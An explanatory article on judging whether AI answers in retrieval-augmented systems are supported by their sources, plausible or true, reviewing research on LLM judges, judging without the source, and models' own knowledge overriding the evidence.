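# Judging whether an AI answer is supported by its sources or merely plausible

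## The difference between plausible, supported and true answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever searches for passages that look relevant to a question, and a language model receives them with the question and writes an answer. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) denotes the query as x, the retriever as R and the retrieved context as R(x), which supplements the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. The method doesn't force the model to keep to that context. The model can miss a sentence in the middle of a long document or fall back on its parametric knowledge, and the reader then gets an answer that comes with a source but makes claims the source doesn't contain.

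Human readers check answers well, but they are slow and expensive, so developers now widely use a second language model to do the scoring, according to *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026). This practice is usually called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model), after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng and colleagues (2023). Zheng and colleagues found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. But they measured which chatbot reply people preferred, and a model that predicts those preferences well may still be poor at judging whether a passage supports a sentence.

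A judge is a person or model that reads an answer and decides whether it is acceptable. A validator is a judge whose decision has consequences, such as releasing the answer to a customer or rewarding the model that wrote it. The evidence is the text that the answer should be based on, usually the retrieved passages. A claim is one checkable statement in the answer.

### Three questions with different inputs

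A judge can ask whether an answer is plausible, whether the evidence supports it, or whether it is true. People run these together easily, because for a good answer from a good source all three come out yes. But they are functions of different things:

- plausible(question, answer): does this look right, given the question and what the judge already believes?
- supported(answer, evidence): does the evidence state or imply every claim in the answer, whatever the judge believes?
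- true(answer, world): are things in fact as the answer has them?

A judge can assess whether an answer is plausible without opening the source, but to assess whether it is supported, the judge has to read the source and set aside its own beliefs. When assessing support, the judge needs the question only to work out what the answer means. For example, "30 days" has no clear meaning until the judge knows what the customer asked.

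In an invented example, a customer asks a shop's AI assistant, "How long do I have to return something?" The retriever finds this passage: "We accept returns within 30 days. Refunds go to the original payment method." The shop takes back sale items on the same terms as everything else. Its staff also require a receipt, which the passage doesn't mention.

| Answer | Plausible? | Supported by the passage? | True? |
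|---|---|---|---|
| "30 days" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "30 days, but sale items are final" | Yes | No, the passage has nothing on sale items | No |
| "60 days" | Yes | No, the passage contradicts it | No |
| "30 days, with a receipt" | Yes | No, the passage has nothing on receipts | Yes |
| "30 days", after the shop has cut the period to 14 days and left the old page online | Yes | Yes | No |

Every answer in the table is plausible. "60 days" is twice the correct figure, but plenty of shops do allow 60 days. The answer about sale items may even look better than the bare "30 days" because it is more detailed, sounds informed, and matches a rule that many shops have. A judge who sees only the question and the answer cannot detect the problem.

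"With a receipt" is a true claim that the evidence doesn't state. People disagree about whether to fault such an answer, since it is right. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives the standard reply with two examples. In the first, the retrieved document is a biography of Shakespeare that mentions only *Hamlet*, and the system correctly answers that Shakespeare wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. In the second, a customer asks whether a software company's Business plan includes single sign-on. The retrieved text lists shared workspaces and priority support, and the system wrongly answers yes. Both times, the system answered from outside the text, so a user who has only the text to check against can't tell the correct answer from the wrong one.

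*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji et al., 2022) acknowledges that correct material from outside the source could improve a summary. Whether to allow such additions depends on what the system is for, but a judge of support only has to report that the source doesn't contain them.

The answer in the last row of the table is supported but false. It is faithful to an out-of-date passage, so a judge of support should accept it, but the customer who comes back on day 20 will be turned away. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example of an answer that is true but unsupported. If the context says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, the answer is correct but unfaithful to its input, and the paper classes it as a hallucination. Unsupported content includes all factual errors only if the context is accurate, a condition that *Rethinking Evaluation for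 LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) mentions in passing ("assuming accurate context"). Whatever an accurate passage states or implies is true, so any false claim must be unsupported. Even then, an unsupported claim can be true, as the receipt example shows.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the difference down in symbols. They work with short reference answers in place of retrieved passages, but the logic carries over. Let R be the reference and c a claim in the answer. R ⊨ c means that R gives sufficient evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c. Then:

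- an answer fails on *faithfulness* if, for at least one claim c, R ⊭ c;
- an answer fails on *factual correctness* if, for at least one claim c, either R ⊨ ¬c, or c is a specific factual claim and c is false.

All the trouble sits in the gap between R ⊭ c and R ⊨ ¬c, between a reference that doesn't establish something and a reference that rules it out. "60 days" fails both tests. So does "sale items are final", on the first because the passage is silent and on the second because the claim is false. "With a receipt" fails the first test only. (The second is not quite a test of truth either. It still trusts the reference wherever the two conflict, so "14 days" would fail it against the shop's outdated page.)

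### How researchers came to separate them

The distinction took shape in work on automatic summarization, where the evidence is the article being summarized. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez and colleagues (2020) divided hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which garble information in the document, and extrinsic ones, which add information that a reader couldn't infer from it. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries they studied contained at least one of these. Extrinsic additions can be true, but over 90% of those in the study were wrong. "Not in the source" was therefore a very good proxy for "false" in those systems, so it's understandable that people got used to treating the two as the same. But the 90% figure depends on the background knowledge those summarizers had learned. The proxy is weaker for models that have learned more, because they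 will add more information that happens to be true. The study hinted at this, since the models that started from pretrained parameters had the highest share of factual additions.

"Hallucination" is now used in two senses. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the word first meant text not grounded in the input, then spread to cover anything fluent and factually wrong. RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues' benchmark of retrieval-based answers, uses the older sense. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that a correct statement can count as a hallucination in RAGTruth if the context doesn't support it. Hallucination rates published by two teams can thus measure different things.

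The most careful attempt to define support on its own came from Google Research. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) defined a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary listener would agree with the statement "According to P, s".

Before applying the test, the judge has to write the sentence out in full. In the running example, a user discussing George Harrison's first solo album asks how old Harrison was when it came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". That reply can't be checked on its own. Written out in full, it becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A passage with Harrison's birth date (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports this version. The passage doesn't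 state his age, so the reader has to subtract, which is allowed because support includes what the evidence implies.

Rashkin and colleagues had annotators work in two stages. The annotators first saw the answer and the conversation before it, without the source, and said whether they could understand everything in the answer. They then saw the source and said whether it fully supported all of the information. Hiding the source at first was crucial, because people who can see it tend to forgive a vague answer by filling in what it must have meant. The instructions told annotators to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy, which was left to a separate task. One unsupported detail was enough to fail the whole answer. In one example from the guidelines, the answer has the New York subway opening "in late 1904", but the document gives only the year. The correct verdict is "not fully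 attributable", even though the subway did open in October 1904.

People could mostly judge answers this way. Across four datasets, pairs of annotators agreed on the support question 88% to 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79. Two of the paper's authors also rated a small sample as experts and were stricter than the annotators. Many of the differences on conversational answers were about names. For example, annotators accepted answers that named John Mayer when the document said "mayer", perhaps because some of them knew who was meant and relied on that knowledge instead of the document alone.

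The framework also detected differences in support that fluent writing would hide. On questions from QReCC, a set of multi-turn conversations, fine-tuned models given the document produced supported answers about 87% of the time, counting only answers that annotators could interpret. Versions that never saw the document did so 22% to 25% of the time. More surprisingly, much of the human-written text that these datasets provide as examples to imitate was also unsupported. Annotators found support for only 54% of the interpretable reference summaries in a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and for only 16% of the interpretable reference replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, whose writers could add their own experiences and opinions. In one QReCC reference answer, the writer says that "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from the 1945 musical *Carousel*, but the passage names the musical without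 giving the year. As with the receipt, the detail is true but unstated, and the writer may have learned it elsewhere.

### GopherCite and the gap between supported and true

A few months later, a team at DeepMind had raters judge plausibility and support separately. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that answers a question and backs the answer with a quotation from a web page found through Google Search. The quotation is always verbatim because the software lets the model quote only strings that occur in the retrieved document, so the model can't invent a quotation, though it can still choose a misleading one.

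Raters judged a GopherCite answer plausible if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply of the kind one might get in conversation, and supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. An answer could meet one standard without the other. Asked for a town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire with a rugby league team, GopherCite answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence about the Castleford Tigers. The answer was plausible but unsupported, because the quotation didn't mention the river or the county. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and gave a quotation that said the same. The answer was supported but not plausible, because it didn't explain why.

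The wording of the second box required GopherCite's raters to mark an answer unsupported if they happened to know it was false, regardless of the quotation. Rashkin and colleagues, by contrast, had told their annotators to disregard the quality of the source. GopherCite's raters could use outside knowledge only to reject an answer, because an answer that needed any information beyond the quotation also failed. So "supported" in the GopherCite results is, at least on paper, a slightly stricter standard than support by the quotation alone.

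The team used these ratings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts human judgments and can be used in place of the raters. It was trained on 33,242 pairs of responses to predict which one people preferred and whether a response was both supported and plausible. Its inputs were the question, the answer and the selected quotation. The rest of the document was left out so that the model would have the same information as a human user, but this meant it couldn't detect whether the next paragraph contradicted the quotation. The team used its scores to pick the best of many candidate answers, to train the system with reinforcement learning, and to decide when the system should reply "I don't know".

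These results come from 2022 models, but they show how much reranking improved the answers. On 115 short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, raters judged the best version's answers both supported and plausible 80% of the time. The same kind of model scored 50% when it gave its first answer without reranking. Human-written answers paired with human-chosen evidence scored 83.5%. On 121 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", which need longer explanations, the best score was 67%. When the model declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions with the lowest reward scores, its scores rose to about 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on the Reddit questions.

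Then the team tried TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions written to draw out popular misconceptions. Raters who saw answer and quotation found 59.3% of responses supported and plausible. Other raters, working from a list of trusted correct and incorrect answers and without the quotations, found 22.2% truthful and informative. The original Gopher model, which quoted nothing, had scored 21.2% on that second measure. Learning to cite had bought essentially no truthfulness. (On truthfulness alone GopherCite did worse, 22.4% against 31.0%, probably in part because it nearly always ventured an answer where the older model sometimes dodged.)

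Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "Wings" and quoted the company's slogan as evidence. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "Burn them" and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported, though their comments suggest they could see that the claims weren't literally true, so the veto in their instructions failed. Menick and colleagues blame the lack of such cases in the training data, but also a problem that is harder to fix, which is that no web page exists to state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. A system that must quote something can therefore find a slogan to support the false answer but nothing to support the true one. Reading the quotation more closely would not fix this, because the problem is the kind of source it comes from.

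### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge can go wrong in two ways: by accepting a bad answer or by complaining about a good one, which is called a *false alarm*. The *false-accept rate* is the share of bad answers that the judge accepts, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of good answers that it complains about. Suppose a judge reads 20 bad answers and 80 good ones. If it accepts 5 of the bad answers and complains about 8 of the good ones, its false-accept rate is 5/20, or 25%, and its false-alarm rate is 8/80, or 10%.

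Plain accuracy is misleading here because a judge that accepts everything would be right about 80 of the 100 answers without catching any of the bad ones. *Balanced accuracy* avoids this by averaging the share of bad answers flagged and the share of good answers accepted. The judge in the example gets (75% + 90%)/2, or 0.825. The judge that accepts everything gets (0% + 100%)/2, or 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

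Published tables differ in which class they call positive. Valjakka and colleagues treat "hallucinated" as the positive class, so a false positive in their tables is a false alarm and a false negative is a false accept. Where researchers treat "acceptable" as the positive class, the labels swap. Confusing the two conventions makes a judge that raises too many false alarms look like one that accepts too many hallucinated answers.

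Their experiment shows how much the choice of question changes these numbers. They took 900 answers that three small models had given to 300 questions, and had a person label each for factual correctness, looking things up where the reference answer didn't settle the matter. Seven judge models then labeled the same answers twice, first under a prompt that asked whether each answer was faithful to the short reference answer, and then under one that asked whether it was factually correct and explained that absence from the reference is not an error. Of the 300 answers from one small model, Mistral-7B, 153 were incorrect and 147 correct. With the faithfulness prompt, the judge GPT-5.4 flagged every incorrect answer but also 144 of the 147 correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.51. With the correctness prompt, the same judge flagged 40 of the same correct answers and accepted 17 of the incorrect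 ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.81.

Claude Opus 4.7's results on the same answers hardly changed, with false alarms falling from 28 to 24 and false accepts rising from 18 to 20. With the first prompt, it already behaved much as it did when asked about correctness. Valjakka and colleagues don't know why two leading models responded so differently to the same instruction. To test what caused the false alarms, they cut the elaborations out of answers and had the answers judged again under the faithfulness prompt. The false-alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

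All these counts are based on labels for factual correctness. Many of GPT-5.4's 144 flags were probably correct answers to the question in its prompt, since a short reference answer seldom contains everything in a longer reply, and they count as false alarms only under those labels.

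## Judging an answer without seeing its source

Many of the judges in use never see the sources. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a general-purpose judge usually gets the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a rubric or a reference answer, and only checks built for retrieval or summarization also get the source text. A developer can still ask a general-purpose judge whether an answer is supported, but its reply can't depend on passages it hasn't seen, which limits how good the reply can be.

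### One answer and two passages

An older passage from the shop's returns policy, "We accept returns within 30 days", supports the shop assistant's answer "You have 30 days". A newer passage, written after the policy changed, contradicts it: "We accept returns within 14 days". A judge that reads only the question and the answer gets the same input in both cases, so it gives the same verdict in both and is wrong in one.

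Language models often respond with some randomness, but that doesn't help. Suppose the judge flags this answer with probability p. It can't tell the two cases apart, so it flags the bad one with probability p and leaves the good one alone with probability 1 − p:

balanced accuracy = (p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 0.5

The p cancels out, so the expected score over any collection of such pairs is 0.5, even if p differs from answer to answer. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) relates the measure to an older statistic, Youden's J, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so this judge's J is zero. The result doesn't depend on how large the judge is, how long it reasons or how much it knows. For example, a judge that knows the shop's current policy is 14 days will flag the answer both times, and it will be wrong about the older passage.

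*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows that a model can often label a claim correctly without seeing the evidence. The researchers used FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against evidence from Wikipedia, and trained a model on the claims alone. It chose the right one of three labels 61.7% of the time, against 33.3% for always giving the same label. Much of this gain came from phrases like "did not" and "failed to", which were common in false claims because the people who wrote them had often negated a statement. The researchers then wrote new claims and passages so that every claim appeared once with evidence for it and once with evidence against it. For example, "Tim Roth is an English actor" appears with a real passage that calls him English and an invented one that calls him American. On the resulting 956 pairs of claims and passages,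 a model that reads only the claim can do no better than guess. The leading FEVER system, which read the evidence as well, dropped from 81.8% to 58.7%, so much of its original score had probably also come from the claims alone.

Kumar and colleagues call a judge that doesn't see the source a blind judge. In most test sets each claim comes with just one passage, so a blind judge can score above 0.5 by using anything in the claim that correlates with the label. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a model trained only on FEVER's claims reached 79.1% on a two-label version of the dataset, while a model that also had the evidence reached 92.2%. A developer who saw only the 79.1% might well think the model was checking claims against evidence.

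### The cost of a second floor

Kumar and colleagues open with a case from RAGTruth. A user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system found three passages and replied that the cost couldn't be determined from them. RAGTruth's human annotators marked this as contradicting the source. Kumar and colleagues showed a judge the answer alone three times, and each time it found nothing wrong. When they added the passages, the same judge flagged the answer and pointed out that the first passage gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and potentially $400 to $500.

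The answer is fluent and cautious, and a system should decline to guess when its passages don't contain the information. The answer is also a claim about the passages, so even an expert on building costs couldn't have checked it without reading them.

To measure how common this is, Kumar and colleagues ran the same judge on the same items with and without the source text, keeping the rest of the prompt and the scoring the same. They used seven public datasets, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the main judge and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison.

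All three authors work at the company Hosho. Before most of their experiments, they wrote down predictions with numerical pass marks. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met their mark and 50 got the direction right. Some experiments had no predictions because they came before the first was recorded or after the last. Kumar and colleagues kept the predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't verify the dates. The paper borrows its theory from cybernetics, the study of control systems, and most of the quantitative predictions drawn from that theory failed. But the basic contrast between judging with and without the source mostly held up.

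The cleanest test of judging without the source is LLM-AggreFact, which collects claims that people have labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. On 1,100 claims, half of them supported, the three judges had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The document helped in all eleven of the benchmark's datasets. With it, the share of supported claims that the judge wrongly rejected fell from 43% to 15%. Given the balanced accuracies, the share of unsupported claims it wrongly accepted must have fallen from about 42% to about 26%.

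Using a more expensive judge made little difference. Opus costs ten times as much as Gemini per output token and about seventeen times as much per input token, yet the three judges' blind scores were within 0.022 of each other. The worst judge with the document beat the best one without it by 0.187. Kumar and colleagues call this a plateau among three judges, not a ceiling. The limit of 0.5 applies to the matched pairs, and a judge that knows more could still score higher on an ordinary benchmark.

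Scoring on RAGTruth compares the characters a judge flags with the characters the annotators marked. The F1 score, between 0 and 1, combines precision (how much of the flagged text was wrong) with recall (how much of the wrong text was flagged). Opus without the source scored 0.217 and Gemini with it scored 0.336. In answers that contained no errors, the blind judges flagged 73% to 80% of the text, against 25% to 57% for judges with the source. So although the blind judge accepted the answer in the second-floor case, one that has been told to look for errors may flag most of the text even in a correct answer.

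This makes it hard to say how many more errors a judge finds with the source. In a larger sample with 562 marked errors, Gemini found 514 with the source and 366 without it when a small language model decided whether each complaint pointed at a marked error. Under a stricter rule, based on overlap between the marked error and the text the judge quoted, the judge without the source did slightly better (95% against 92%) because it quoted so much of each answer. No person checked either set of matches. The LLM-AggreFact scores are better evidence because they don't depend on matching.

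Reading the answer more closely doesn't make up for not seeing the source either. When Kumar and colleagues gave the blind judge a detector for contradictions within the answer, the share of errors the judge found fell from 65% to 30%, because an answer that contradicts its source is usually internally consistent.

Seeing the source helps a judge little on some tasks and hurts on others. On long-document summaries, it raised the judge's balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, perhaps because the judge couldn't make use of so much text. In translations from English, seeing the original sentence lowered the share of errors found by 7 points for German and 11 for Russian. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 kinds of error by where the evidence for them lies. The source raised the share of errors found by 21 points on average when the evidence lay wholly outside the output, and lowered it by 10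 when the evidence lay wholly inside, as with a grammatical slip.

### What happens when the judge gets the wrong text

Many developers already have a good answer to each test question and may want to show the judge that answer instead of a long source. Kumar and colleagues tried this on FRANK, a set of news summaries whose sentences people have labeled for factual errors. Each article also has a human-written summary.

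| What Gemini saw besides the summary | Bad sentences flagged | Good sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The human-written summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article and the human-written summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge only the human-written summary worked no better than giving it nothing, and adding the summary to the article removed most of the article's benefit. This is probably because two faithful summaries of one article can include different facts, so a sentence that is in the article but not in the human-written summary looks unsupported. Correct elaborations looked unsupported to GPT-5.4 in a similar way when Valjakka and colleagues gave it a short reference answer. It's less clear why the judge relied on the summary when it also had the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest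 that comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, but they didn't test this.

For questions with a single correct answer, the result was the opposite. On question-answering items from HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and hallucinated answers, Gemini scored 0.645 when given only the question and the answer, 0.852 when also given the supporting passage, and 0.919 when given the reference answer instead of the passage. The last score is high partly because correct answers repeat the reference and are therefore easy to recognize.

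Kumar and colleagues found that a judge raised more false alarms with a plausible but wrong document than with no document. They gave it the source for a different RAGTruth item, matched for task and length, and it averaged 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the true source. The judge also found more of the marked errors with the wrong document than with none (76% against 61%), apparently because it flagged more text and some of the flags landed on errors. A retriever that fetches the wrong page could therefore leave a judge worse informed than having no page would, and a developer who tracks only the share of errors caught would see an improvement.

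Adding irrelevant documents to the true source mattered much less. With ten added, the judge still found 87% of the errors, down from 92%.

Models that write answers depend on their material in a similar way. On 500 HaluEval questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 32% correctly with no passage, 93% with the right passage, and 20% with a passage from another question. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 45%, 95%, and 20% correctly in the same three conditions.

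### How much of the source the judge needs

Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on 166 RAGTruth answers, giving it only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source. It raised slightly more false alarms, 3.73 per error-free answer compared with 3.36, and so missed the pass mark set in advance. False alarms nearly tripled when the judge got everything except those sentences.

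How the task was presented to the judge also mattered. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite one for every error it reported, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors found dropped by only half a point. Telling the judge exactly what counted as an error had a larger effect, cutting false alarms by an average of 3.59 per error-free answer across the combinations they tried. But asking the judge to restate the source first lowered balanced accuracy on long-document summaries from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were mostly faithful.

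These are single runs with one judge, all on one dataset except the restatement test, which used HaluEval. Still, they suggest that a developer who leaves out the source to save money could keep most of its benefit by sending a few well-chosen sentences from it.

### A small entailment model in place of the judge

If reading the source matters more than general ability, a much smaller model might be enough. Kumar and colleagues used an entailment model, which is trained to tell whether one text follows from another, to compare the claims in an answer with the sentences of the source. They recorded support and conflict as links in a graph and counted a fixed set of patterns in the graph as errors. On 390 RAGTruth answers, this system found 92.7% of the marked errors, while Gemini with the source found 91.5%. The system also raised fewer false alarms, 5.6 per error-free answer compared with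 Gemini's 7.5.

The entailment model did far worse without the graph. When it compared texts pair by pair, it found only 64% of the errors, and its median confidence that the source implied a claim was almost as high for hallucinated claims (0.986) as for good ones (0.995).

The graph failed on summaries, which reword their source heavily. The entailment model tends to treat a paraphrase as unsupported. It flagged 96% of HaluEval's hallucinated summaries but also 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522. On LLM-AggreFact, the graph scored 0.621, well below the published 0.750 for MiniCheck, a small model built for checking claims against documents.

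With no source, the graph flagged every claim, so it caught every error but also raised 9.45 false alarms per error-free answer. In a sense this is right, because no claim is supported when there is no evidence.

### Revising an answer on a blind judge's advice

In the cases so far, the judge's mistakes affected only a score. In many systems, though, the judge's report goes back to the model that wrote the answer, which then revises it. On three tasks, Kumar and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback for this loop, including a bare instruction to revise and a perfect report based on the correct results. Programs scored the revisions, so no judge graded its own advice. The table shows the share of revisions that were correct after one round with Gemini as the judge.

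| Feedback | Instruction following (IFEval) | Questions (HaluEval) | Arithmetic (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Only "revise" | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Judge with the source or task | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Perfect report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

IFEval's instructions contain requirements that a program can check, such as length, format and keywords. The blind judge saw the response but not the instruction. Its feedback led the models to fix 90 unmet requirements and break 331 they had already met. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly criticized 185 of the 331, and edits aimed at something else broke the other 146. In a three-round version on 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

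Because a judge that can't see the instruction at all is an extreme case, Kumar and colleagues also tried one that saw the user's request but not the formatting requirements, as if those were in a hidden system prompt. One round of its feedback lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points, to almost 14 points below the share met with only an instruction to revise.

The blind judge's feedback was clearly worse than no feedback only on instruction following. The HaluEval test is closest to an ordinary retrieval system, because the judge saw the question and the answer but not the supporting passage. Accuracy on that test fell by 3.7 points with the judge's feedback and by 3.0 points with the bare instruction, a difference too small to mean much. On arithmetic, the bare instruction did the most harm, leading the model to change 69 of 265 correct solutions.

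Seeing the source didn't guarantee useful feedback either. On a subset of the IFEval responses, Gemini's feedback faulted the responses on about 52% of the requirements they had met, even though Gemini could read the instruction. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, its feedback lowered the scores on all three tasks when it couldn't see the source and raised them by 6 to 16 points when it could. Two repeat runs gave the same pattern.

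### When the judge's own knowledge makes up for a missing source

What a judge learned in training can help it recognize false claims even without the source. Where most unsupported claims are also false, this will raise its score for judging support, even though it can't determine from its training what a passage contains.

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had four small models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, judge whether short answers were correct, first from their own knowledge and then with the top three results of a web search. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the judges correctly judged 68% to 78% of one model's answers without the search and 79% to 86% with it. On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and works, the figures were 44% to 68% without the search and 84% to 88% with it. For both models whose answers were judged,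 and on all four question sets, the weakest judge with search results did at least as well as the strongest judge without them. Today's best models are far larger and know more, so the gap on trivia would probably be narrower for them.

Answers about specialized material are harder to judge without the source. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) tested ten recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on questions about Mexican regulations. The models answered 16% to 36% correctly from memory and 97% to 100% when given the relevant text. The test measured answering rather than judging, but a model that doesn't know a regulation can't reliably recognize a mistake about it. The same problem arises with company policies, private contracts and last week's news, which are common reasons for building a retrieval system.

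A judge's beliefs can also lead it to reject a correct answer. In Kumar and colleagues' HaluEval test, the blind judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.790 without the question and 0.645 with it. It flagged 20% of the correct answers when it didn't see the question and 54% when it did. The researchers suspect that seeing the question led the judge to produce its own answer and compare the given one with it, though the two prompts also differed in wording.

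A judge can be confident even when it lacks the knowledge to assess an answer. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), three judges that had to rely on their own knowledge were highly confident on average but agreed poorly with the correct labels. Badshah and colleagues address this by calibration, using questions with known answers to find how confident a judge must be for its accepted verdicts to stay within a chosen error rate. They run a web search only when the judge's confidence is below that threshold. With a permitted error rate of 20%, their largest judge could settle 87% of the TriviaQA answers from its own knowledge, but only 15% of the PopQA answers. With web search as a fallback, it could settle all the answers in both datasets.

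A search helps only if it finds something relevant. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) had language models check social-media posts about the climate against a collection of 394,269 scientific abstracts. The search usually missed the right abstracts, and the models were less accurate with the abstracts it did find than with the post alone, though the wording of the posts may have revealed some of the correct labels, as in FEVER. Replacing the retrieved text with evidence chosen by people raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points, depending on the model.

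All of this helps a judge decide whether a claim is true. But when a claim is true and the source doesn't state it, as with the shop's rule about receipts, better knowledge makes a blind judge more likely to misjudge support, because it will recognize the claim as correct and accept it. Having the text doesn't fully remove the problem. Badshah and colleagues give the judge search results but tell it to "use your best judgment" when the results are inconclusive, so it can still rely on its prior knowledge for those items.

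## When the judge's own knowledge overrides the source

Giving the judge the source lets it check whether the answer is supported, but it can still decide from what it learned in training. Researchers test for this by asking the model without a source to find out what it believes, then checking whether its verdicts follow the source or that belief.

A judge's beliefs can cause both false alarms and false accepts. Suppose the shop's passage reads "We accept returns within 10 years". A judge that finds this implausible may reject the answer "You have 10 years", which is a false alarm because the passage supports it. If the passage gives the usual 30 days, the judge may wrongly accept "30 days, with a receipt" because shops often require one. A judge may make one of these errors often and the other rarely, so each needs its own evidence.

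### Attestation bias

The clearest evidence of false accepts comes from older models. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B pairs of short sentences and asked whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis). A judge of support answers the same question about a source and a claim. The researchers also asked each model, without the premise, whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. If the model answered "true", they counted the hypothesis as attested, meaning that the model's training text probably contained it in some form.

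In the main test, they replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one and kept the names. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the replacement, "George Bush resided in Texas", doesn't. After this change, nearly every "yes" was a false accept. LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to give one when it had called the hypothesis true, GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely, and PaLM 2.0 times. (A check by hand found that 9.6% of the new premises did imply their hypotheses by accident, so a few of the "yes" answers were right.)

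McKenna and colleagues named this attestation bias. LLaMA and PaLM had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions, so the bias must arise in that first stage of training. GPT-3.5 had also been trained to follow instructions, but it still showed the bias.

The bias is easy to miss because it often leads to the right answer. "Google bought YouTube" implies "Google owns YouTube", and a model that answers yes only because it has learned that the second sentence is true will get this pair right. It will get the reverse pair wrong, because a company can own another without having bought it. McKenna and colleagues therefore scored the two kinds of pair separately, on a scale where guessing gets 0 and perfect performance gets 100. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where this habit gives the right answer and 10.8 on pairs where it gives the wrong one. LLaMA fell from 65.5 to 8.1 and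 PaLM from 79.1 to 31.5.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3-70B. Both models scored above 80 when their belief agreed with the right answer and almost exactly 0 when it disagreed, as it did for 828 of the 1,784 pairs. The errors on those pairs include false alarms as well as false accepts. For example, "lions are fed on hay" implies "lions eat hay", but a model may reject that inference because lions normally eat meat.

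Liu and colleagues then tried to use this bias to improve the model's answers. They had the model swap in other names until it judged the premise true, asked it about roughly ten such versions, and averaged the answers. If a true premise implies the hypothesis, the hypothesis is also true, so the bias now tends to favor the correct answer. Llama's score rose from 0 to 24 on the hard pairs but fell from 81 to 70 on the easy ones. The method depends on general relations, such as buying and owning, that hold whatever the names are, so it would be hard to apply to one shop's returns policy.

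### Hiding the names

McKenna and colleagues suspected that the models used names to recall memorized information. To test this, they turned sentences like "India exports tons of rice" into "location X exports tons of food Y", which doesn't change whether one sentence implies another. Yet GPT-3.5 recognized 92% of the genuine implications with the original names, 76% with the labels, and 55% when the researchers replaced the original names with other well-known ones. The labels also narrowed GPT-3.5's gap between easy and hard pairs from 74 points to 48.

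Masking names reveals how much a model relies on memory but does little to correct it. When Liu and colleagues masked names, scores on the hard pairs rose only from about 0 to 0.5 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and to 2.4 for Llama.

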